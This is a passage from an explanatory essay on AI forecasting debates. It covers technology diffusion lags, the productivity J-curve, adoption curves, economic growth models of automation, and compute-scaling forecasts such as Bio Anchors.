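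| Computers in the US | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | About 25 years |

The delays seem to be getting shorter, which weakens the case for projecting electricity's forty-year delay onto AI. But the trend depends heavily on the starting points. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 and electronic computers existed by the mid-1940s, so the delay could be 140 years for steam and 50 for computers. AI's starting point is also debatable, since it could be the first research programs of the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Counting from 2022, a delay like the microprocessor's would end in the late 2040s.

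Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Comin and Hobijn used the growth in each technology's use within a country to estimate how long after its invention it had first arrived there. The average lag was 45 years, ranging from more than a century for steamships to about 14 years for personal computers. Newer technologies consistently arrived sooner.

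The 45-year figure cited in arguments about AI is an average over poor countries as well as rich ones, and for many of them the wait was mostly for a foreign invention to reach them. It is therefore weak evidence of how long the United States will take to absorb a technology that American companies sell online. It also leaves out the time between a technology's arrival and its widespread use. Comin and Martí Mestieri studied that second stage in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Early arrival evidently doesn't guarantee heavy use, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this distinction between the two.

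Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, describes AI as less than five years into a revolution that could take a century in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026). He accepts comparisons with the industrial revolution in terms of the technology's scale, but thinks that society now has more inertia than it did then, and that AI has given most people few tangible new goods.

### The productivity J-curve

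Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formalised part of David's account in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The paper covers general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and which prompt further inventions. To benefit from one, firms have to invest in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised data. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and its path resembles a J.

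Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 90 units with the same staff, so productivity seems to drop by 10 percent. But the firm has also produced a better way of working, which the figures don't count. When the ten return to production and the full staff makes 110 units, productivity seems to jump by 22 percent. Some of that jump is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

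Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the size of such hidden investments from the stock market values of companies that had bought a lot of computer equipment and software. With these investments included, their estimate of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. The exact number is uncertain because the method assumes that investors valued the companies sensibly.

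For AI, the J-curve explains how heavy investment can coexist with flat productivity figures. Weak figures are therefore poor evidence against the fast-change view, since one would expect them in the early years of any important general-purpose technology, though one would also expect them from a technology that fails to raise productivity. The model doesn't fix how long the curve lasts, and it would play out much faster if firms could reorganise in months instead of years.

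### What an adoption curve implies

The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, gives a sociological explanation. A few early adopters show others what a tool can do, and most people wait until it is obviously useful and easy to learn. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, speeds up as their number grows, and slows again when only holdouts remain. The author, a scholar of technology studies, thinks people have so far taken up generative AI in an entirely ordinary way.

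The simplest S-curve is the logistic. If *s* is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, and *k* is a growth parameter, then

ds/dt = *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, *s*/(1 − *s*), then grows exponentially at rate *k*. Going from 10 to 90 percent adoption raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase that takes ln(81)/*k* years, or about 4.4/*k*.

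| | *k* = 0.15 a year | *k* = 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 90 percent | 29 years | 7 years |
| From 1 to 50 percent | 31 years | 8 years |
| Fastest growth, at the halfway point | 4 percentage points a year | 15 percentage points a year |
| Share three years after reaching 1 percent | 1.6 percent | 5.8 percent |

The slower curve is close to the history of factory electrification, which grew from 5 percent in 1899 to 50 percent twenty years later. That growth implies a *k* of about 0.147. With a *k* of 0.6, it would have taken about five years.

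The dispute about diffusion is largely about which value of *k* fits AI. The last row of the table suggests that a few years of data should settle it, because the two curves separate early, but the answer depends on what one counts. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, which implies a *k* well above 0.6. But according to the same study, AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Reorganising a firm around AI is the closest equivalent to giving each machine its own motor, and nobody has a comparable series for the share of firms that have done it.

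Research on energy has a similar problem. Grubler (2016) notes that people usually measure the speed of an energy transition by when market shares pass set thresholds, and argues that a transition is a change in a whole system rather than in one technology or fuel. By that standard, the 40 percent figure describes the spread of a product, whereas the incremental view is mostly about change in the whole system.

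### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the boldest users will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, IT specialists and training sessions before it can install such a tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Because a chatbot is general and in some ways like a person, people can fit it into their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. The team therefore considers electricity a poor guide, since most of the forty years went on rebuilding factories, which a chatbot doesn't require.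 It concedes that robots and factory equipment will meet more obstacles.

Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags have shrunk over time. That finding would support this argument, but the reply doesn't use it and is based instead on the claim that AI is unlike earlier technologies.

The team also denies that hours of use are a good measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Several media outlets suspected that American officials had used a chatbot to calculate tariff rates in 2025, but the government denied it. If they did, a single session would have affected world trade.

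A more serious challenge is that AI could have large effects even if only a few organizations adopt it. In *AI 2027* the decisive users are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models in their own research. If that research produces superintelligence, the AI could help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Almost all of this could happen while most firms had barely begun to adopt AI, so the length of the economy-wide S-curve would hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has no real answer to the military part of this challenge, because it explicitly excludes military AI.

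The reply also rejects the essay's lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The two decades that self-driving cars needed therefore reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and future AI may learn better. This is a fair objection to treating slow learning as a permanent limit, but the comparison leaves out the roughly sixteen years of experience with moving objects and other people's behaviour that teenagers bring to their first lesson. The argument is also less persuasive for medicine, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait to see whether patients in a trial survive.

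### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer point by point because they think the reply mostly doesn't address their argument. They do answer on the speed of adoption, where they distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, a total that included the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 percent probably reflects different questions more than different doctors, and it shows how little the two sides agree even about the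 present.

Narayanan and Kapoor also changed their minds about why AI seems to be arriving unusually fast. They had attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. In the 1990s, people came to the internet gradually as computers became cheaper and websites multiplied, and they had time to practise at work or at a friend's house. With AI, people can try a new use the day they hear about it, so they constantly have to decide whether to bother. They think removing this one delay makes diffusion slightly faster but makes it feel dramatically faster.

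They argue that the remaining obstacles are mostly not the kind AI can clear itself. Earlier technologies have already made the economy efficient, so the steps AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks, because the institution has failed to reform. In legal services, they add, faster work can escalate the contest between opposing sides, with little benefit to society. These are good examples of delays that better software wouldn't remove. It is harder to say whether they would survive AI that could do nearly everything a capable official, lobbyist or engineer does, and we can't judge from history, because no earlier technology could do those jobs.

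Narayanan and Kapoor see no middle ground with *AI 2027* because they regard the two positions as coherent worldviews with different accounts of how technology causes social change. In their account, external limits on an AI's power remain as the AI improves, while in *AI 2027* a sufficiently capable AI overcomes them. Compromising on a date for upheaval, such as 2045, would not settle which account is true, and mixing parts of each could produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", and they admit in a footnote that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. When the *AI 2027* team presses them for a picture of 2035 or 2045, they answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. That answer is frustrating for anyone trying to test their theory, and it makes the incremental view harder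 to refute than a forecast should be.

Two months later, in the joint essay published by Asterisk, the *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks fairly gradually as they come to trust AI with them. The remaining disagreement is largely about where strong AGI could come from. The *AI 2027* authors expect companies to create it by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create it in a laboratory, because a system has to learn such abilities through use in the world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

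The argument from history is strong for AI that works as a tool within organisations that people run. Such AI should face the delays that David described, though perhaps shorter ones. The comparison with electric motors is much weaker for AI that goes beyond that role.

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the incremental view after another year of rapid progress, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on removing obstacles. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask whether trials could be made faster, a question they say many sceptics don't reach. If such reforms succeeded, historical delays would become a worse guide to AI, partly because people had learned from studying them.

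### A dispute about how to read history

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, study the wider debate over whether AGI will transform society. They conclude that "transformationalists" and "skeptics" disagree less about the technology than about the history and future of technological change. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

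The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he argues that every new technology builds on the last and rises more steeply, so the series adds up to exponential growth. Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to spread, which looks gradual if each curve is considered separately, but Kurzweil sees acceleration across the series. The shrinking delays between invention and payoff fit both readings.

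Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on those who consider the transformation inevitable, and they have a good cautionary example in the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, and he later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

Fisher and Severini's conclusion applies better to some parts of this dispute than to others. How quickly firms reorganise around AI and whether AI companies can automate their own research are empirical questions, and evidence on both should accumulate within years. Their conclusion applies better to the question of which past events to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents are machines that people had to learn to use. *AI 2027* predicts something closer to a new population of workers that can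 learn to use the machines themselves. The record of steam engines and electric motors can't show which description will fit AI.

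## What economic models say about slow and explosive growth

Standard growth theory gives very different answers depending on whether economists treat AI as a better kind of machine or as a new supply of workers. A better machine adds to output roughly what it saves, while workers that companies can manufacture would remove the main limit on how fast an economy grows. Korinek and colleagues point out that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and that many come from frameworks that are hard to compare. Much of the difference between estimates depends on how much human work stays essential and how quickly that amount shrinks.

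### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. The paper relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is approximately the share of tasks it affects multiplied by the average saving on them. If AI affects 5 percent of tasks, weighted by cost, and makes them 14 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7 percent.

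Acemoglu's first draft put the gain at almost exactly that figure, 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered it to less than 0.55 percent, because the early studies of AI covered tasks that are easy to learn. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, warns readers not to mistake the ten-year total for a yearly gain, and adds that 0.71 points *a year* would have been plausible. Acemoglu's estimate had barely changed by June 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported it as roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade.

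Others have done the same multiplication and got much higher figures. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Anthropic, using records of what people do with its AI model Claude, got 0.7 to 1.8 points, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of much weaker systems than those of 2026, so his estimate of the share of tasks affected is probably too low now.

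But even an extra 1.8 percentage points a year would only about double American growth, and no plausible inputs would produce explosive growth. The method adds up savings on existing tasks over a decade and has no term for AI that does research or helps to build more AI. It is therefore a sensible way to estimate the value of chatbots, but a poor way to predict the effects of machines that could do every job.

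### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also expects slow growth, but he assumes much more powerful AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) asks what happens if machines can perform every task a person can. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that growth may well accelerate. He expects the acceleration to be slow because of weak links, which are necessary tasks that stay slow and limit total output however fast the other tasks become. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. So although a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

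American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that brought electric light, aircraft, antibiotics and the internet. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article suggests on his blog, Conversable Economist, that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

A small example shows how a weak link limits output. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and each unit takes a fixed mix of tasks. AI then does the work of 80 of them for free. If those 80 go home, output stays at 100 units, because the other 20 are already doing all they can. If all 80 switch to the remaining tasks, five times as many people do them and output rises to 500 units. It can't rise further, however good AI becomes at the tasks it took over.

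Whether a fivefold increase in output is explosive depends on how long it takes. Over 30 years, it means growth of 5.5 percent a year. Over ten years it means 17.5 percent, close to the pace of Christiano's "slow" takeoff, and over six years about 30 percent. The bottleneck is the same size in all three cases. The jobs that sceptics often say AI won't be able to do limit only how far output can rise, and the growth rate along the way depends just as much on how quickly AI takes over everything else.

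Real production is more flexible than a fixed mix. Economists measure the flexibility with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. At zero, tasks come in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, no task is essential, and an infinite supply of any one of them would make output infinite. Weak links exist whenever σ is below 1. If AI does part of the economy's work for free and *f* is the share it can't do, output grows by a factor of

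*f*^(−σ/(1−σ)) if the freed workers stay idle, or

*f*^(−1/(1−σ)) if they all move to the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the first formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to illustrate the power of weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the second in *Explosive growth from AI automation* to argue that growth could explode despite weak links. The second formula's result is always larger by a factor of 1/*f*.

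| Share of work AI can't do | σ | Output multiplied by, if freed workers stay idle | Output multiplied by, if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (AI does all software work) | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 67% (AI does all cognitive work) | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |

The first two rows contain Jones and Tonetti's best-known illustrations. Infinite free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, and infinite free cognitive work would make it less than a fifth richer. Both figures assume that the amount of all other work stays the same. That is reasonable for a year or two, because a redundant programmer can't quickly become an electrician, but over decades people do change jobs. The last column allows for this but overstates the gains, because it assumes that everyone who moves is as good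 at the new work as the people already doing it.

Jones and Tonetti also disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu think values below about a third are probably too low, and cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy. But those estimates measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour, whereas Jones and Tonetti's σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When firms can hand tasks from people to machines, capital will replace labour more easily than one task replaces another, so the higher estimates don't refute 0.3. Once AI does 95 percent of the work, the gains are large even at 0.3.

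### Jones and Tonetti's projections

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let workers move and automation spread over time. They first estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. Since nobody keeps records of which tasks firms automate, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks that an industry has always needed and to judge how automated each was in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". On these estimates, at least 87 percent of productivity growth in American business since 1950 would have been lost if firms had automated no more tasks after that year. Machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs, so the gains came from moving work from people to machines.

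The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's figure for the pace of automation. If that figure is twice the true pace, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the future, better machines raise output, some of that output funds research, and the research improves the machines until automating more tasks becomes worthwhile. They run two versions, which they regard as extremes, with the real future somewhere between.

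| | AI continues the historical pattern | AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

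Infinite income is impossible. The equations break down at that point, and the result shows only that growth would become extremely fast before then. The second version also starts at about twice the actual growth rate, so its dates are better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

In this model, an extra 1 percent of output funds research and machines that eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, because each round of feedback adds more than the one before. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less and growth settles down. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the historical version and 2.06 for the computer version. Even a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth will eventually reach 19 percent a year, but so gradually that few people alive today would notice.

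In the historical version, where automation continues at its old pace, an economy that always needs people for 3 percent of tasks follows almost the same path for 75 years as one that automates everything. At that pace, the long-running argument about whether some jobs will always need people hardly matters for this century, but it matters a great deal if automation moves at the pace of computers.

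Critics on the fast-change side mostly object to the pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects automation much earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes the more technical objection that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a set pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. This is true, but firms have always had that incentive, so the historical data already include some of its effect. The same essay points out that the model has no stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which is a more serious omission because the fast-change view is about such workers.

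Jones also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, a point many summaries of the weak-link argument leave out. Almost every task has to improve before growth takes off, but breaking one link can be enough to cause a disaster. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at writing software could help someone attack the financial system.

### Growth when AI can replace all labour

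An ordinary economy can turn its output into more machines, buildings and power stations, but not into more people. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the last, so investment can't sustain growth by itself. Long-run growth has to come from new ideas, and the number of people who produce them rises slowly. In a review written at the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to do any job would remove this limit, because companies could then get more labour by building more chips.

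The feedback works as follows:

1. Doubling every worker and every machine doubles output even if nobody has a new idea, because a company can build a copy of each factory.
2. More AI workers also do more research. Existing estimates of how hard new ideas are to find imply that twice the research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent.
3. Doubling all inputs therefore raises output 2.5-fold. An economy that reinvests a constant share now invests 2.5 times as much on top of twice the inputs, so its inputs grow a quarter faster than before.
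4. The next doubling comes sooner and raises the growth rate by a quarter again.

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Its rate keeps rising, unlike the constant rate of exponential growth, and it would reach infinity on a finite date if nothing stopped it. Growth would still accelerate if shortages of land or energy meant that doubling the inputs raised output by only 65 percent before counting new ideas, because the threshold is about 60 percent.

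Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. The growth rate would then be constant, and it would depend on what an AI worker cost and how much of its output the economy reinvested. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimated that enough computing hardware to match a human brain cost $15,000. At that price, reinvesting a fifth of output would produce growth of 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth. But nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. If it is ten times their best guess, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware prices were halving every two and a half years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

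In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also becomes explosive once machines do every task, as it does in most standard models. Economists who predict modest growth rarely dispute this mathematics, but they doubt that AI will soon be able to do every task, or they distrust equations that nobody has tested anywhere near growth of 30 percent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, who expected modest growth even with very capable AI, presumably had one of these doubts.

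Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine objections and judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They take regulation seriously, because training advanced AI needs large and visible computing facilities, but doubt that governments would forgo such large gains for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to protect its industrial technology, but smugglers got both out and Parliament eventually dropped the bans. On energy, they calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much power as people use.

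They find slow automation more persuasive. A 10,000-fold increase in output would not be explosive if it took 80 years, since growth would average about 12 percent a year. But they consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible transition, and expect most of the growth to come near the end. If firms automated 1 percent of tasks every year, output would rise slowly at first and then extremely fast, because the last few tasks would hold back all the others until they were automated too.

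Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, provided that AI able to do most or all human work arrives this century. They call any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. Although each of the nine objections is unlikely to be decisive, together they lower the odds considerably. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of being decisive, the chance that none was would be only 39 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true odds are better than this calculation suggests, because an AI clever enough to get around one obstacle would probably get around others.

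### The argument from long-run history

Steady economic growth of 2 percent a year looks normal over the past 150 years but very unusual over the past 10,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth rates have risen roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and several researchers have taken this as evidence that growth rates could rise again.

Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth sped up over history because more people have more ideas. Before modern times, better technology mostly made populations larger instead of richer, and larger populations invented more and grew faster. Kremer found that the growth rate of world population had been roughly proportional to its size from prehistory until the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed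 by the Americas, Australia and finally Tasmania.

Robin Hanson saw a series of steps in the same history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Another step of similar size would shorten the doubling time to a few weeks. In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and its central path went to infinity in 2047.

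The data are a serious weakness. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, and the early figures are largely guesses about population. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that these figures can't establish that growth accelerated smoothly. A long era of very slow growth followed by one break, the industrial revolution, fits them about as well. If that break came from changes in institutions, as some economic historians believe, it doesn't imply that another is due.

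The acceleration has also stopped. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic curve for world population in the journal *Science* that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was a little over 8 billion. Birth rates had fallen as people grew richer, so higher output no longer led to more people who could have ideas.

Holders of the fast-change view reply that AI would restore the broken link, since a richer economy could build more AI researchers. This good reply makes the historical argument depend on AI being able to replace researchers, which is the point in dispute. Roodman's 2047 date is not based on any information about AI. Erdil and Besiroglu offer a cruder calculation. Growth has met one major bottleneck, slowing population growth, while accelerating thirtyfold. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of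 meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. They put the risk much lower after considering specific bottlenecks.

An August 2026 essay in Asterisk suggests that starting beliefs may divide economists and technologists more than their beliefs about AI do. For example, someone who starts with the last 150 years needs very strong evidence to expect 20 percent growth, while someone who starts with the last 10,000 needs much less, though companies could not manufacture workers in either period.

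### Late automation followed by explosive growth

By 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In an interview with Patel that year, they said they expected full automation to come late and explosive growth to follow. Erdil expected that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner.

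They gave much the same account of technology as the incrementalists. Besiroglu said that talk of an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", even though transport, law, finance and farming all changed together. Erdil's example was the light bulb, which was of little use until Thomas Edison also built power stations and lines. Similarly, solar panels became cheap because companies made huge numbers of them and learned from doing so. In their view, research matters less than most AI commentators think, and the whole economy has to grow along with it.

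Erdil and Besiroglu still expected this broad growth to become explosive once AI could supply the labour. China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year for long periods by accumulating capital, while its workforce grew comparatively little. With AI, capital and labour would both multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore hold the fast-change view, although they reject the usual story of a few AI companies racing ahead of everyone else. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation had moved to 2040 by November 2026. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029.

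### How hard the technologies are to build

Growth models lump all technology together, so they can't show how long it would take to build any particular thing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that this is a large gap in the fast-change case. It cites Cotra's prediction that superhuman AI agents will probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light a year or two after they start inventing technology. The prediction assumes that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, which researchers have studied and Epoch AI finds quite plausible. It also assumes that enough such AIs could build these things within a couple of years. That depends on how difficult they are to build, which hardly anyone has tried to work out.

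Epoch AI wants some researchers to do so in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do. It might replace any remote worker, for instance, and need one high-end chip to run. The number of AIs, their speed and their access to machinery also matter.
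3. Estimate how long such AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

People have sometimes done well at working out the engineering of future technologies. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it selected these successes and that the full record would look worse. The method is also limited, since both men showed that a technology was possible but not how soon anyone would build it.

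In response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that are each only as good as the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology in a few years, so could smarter ones. If they couldn't, smarter ones still might, but the failure would at least identify which abilities the argument depends on.

Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of the kind it wants, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double it in weeks. People disagree about whether robots will be abundant and skilled enough. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and multiply themselves without people. Cotra thinks this could happen very soon, while Lee thinks it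 may never happen. Their discussion focuses on the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and on the practical knowledge that workers have but never write down.

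## The fast-change case from growth in computing power

In the growth models, output can rise extremely fast once AI does nearly all the work, but nobody can use the models to predict when that will happen. Many people who hold the fast-change view base their dates on the growth of training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Outsiders can estimate training compute from chip sales, electricity supplies and what companies publish about their models, and increasing it has reliably produced better AI. Someone who knows how fast it is growing, and can guess how much a very capable AI would need, can estimate when to expect one.

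### How the growth rates multiply

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2, so together they account for roughly all of the growth in compute. Most of that growth comes from spending, since better chips alone would have raised compute by only about half each year on a constant budget.

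Researchers also find ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. In 2024 a team at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which makes algorithms nearly three times as efficient each year. The team's range was five to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times, so this estimate is much less certain than the one for growth in compute.

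Forecasters combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If each year companies train models with four times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year (4 × 3). After four years, it is about 20,000 times as large.

| Assumption | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | After four years |
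|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 4× | 3× | 12× | About 20,000× |
| Epoch AI's current figure for compute | 5× | 3× | 15× | About 50,000× |
| Spending stops growing, chips still improve | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | About 400× |

The last row is probably too generous, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and a level budget might slow them down too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this arithmetic in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that added compute and better algorithms each roughly tripled effective compute every year, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. From this he argued that by 2027 AI might improve as much again as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a jump he compared to going from a preschooler to a bright high-school student.

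### Scaling laws

The arithmetic matters only if more compute keeps producing better AI. The main evidence that it does is a set of regularities that AI researchers call scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and developers track its error with a number called the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that loss falls as a power of compute, provided the model and its training data grow in proportion:

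*L* = *a* × *C*^(−0.05)

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *a* is a constant. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4 percent. The percentage fall is the same for a small experiment as for the largest model. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

An incrementalist can fairly call these returns terrible, because each equal step of improvement requires a constant multiple of all the compute used before. If a company added the same amount of compute every year, the first doubling might take one year, the next two years and the one after that four, and progress would soon be hard to notice. But companies have been multiplying their compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives a loss that falls by 7.7 percent every year. Progress along the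 same curve can therefore be smooth and predictable as well as rapid, and its speed comes from the companies' budgets.

The law also can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. When researchers at DeepMind refined the formula in 2022, they included a floor below which loss can't fall.

A bigger gap for forecasting is that nobody cares about loss for its own sake. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but said some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict. A small fall in loss might change nothing a user would notice, or it might enable a model to write working code. Yudkowsky's argument that a slightly weaker AI could have a small fraction of the impact and Christiano's reply to it are therefore both compatible with a perfectly smooth loss curve.

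### Cotra's forecast from the human brain

To get a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute is enough. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to estimate this in a long draft report for Open Philanthropy in 2020, which readers usually call "Bio Anchors" because it takes its reference points from biology. In outline, the method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs. A common central guess is 10^15 operations a second, though it could be wrong by a factor of 100.
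2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine with similar abilities. A low estimate is what one brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations. A high estimate is all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Several estimates based on how neural networks learn fall in between.
3. Project when falling prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would make each amount affordable, and weight the results by plausibility.

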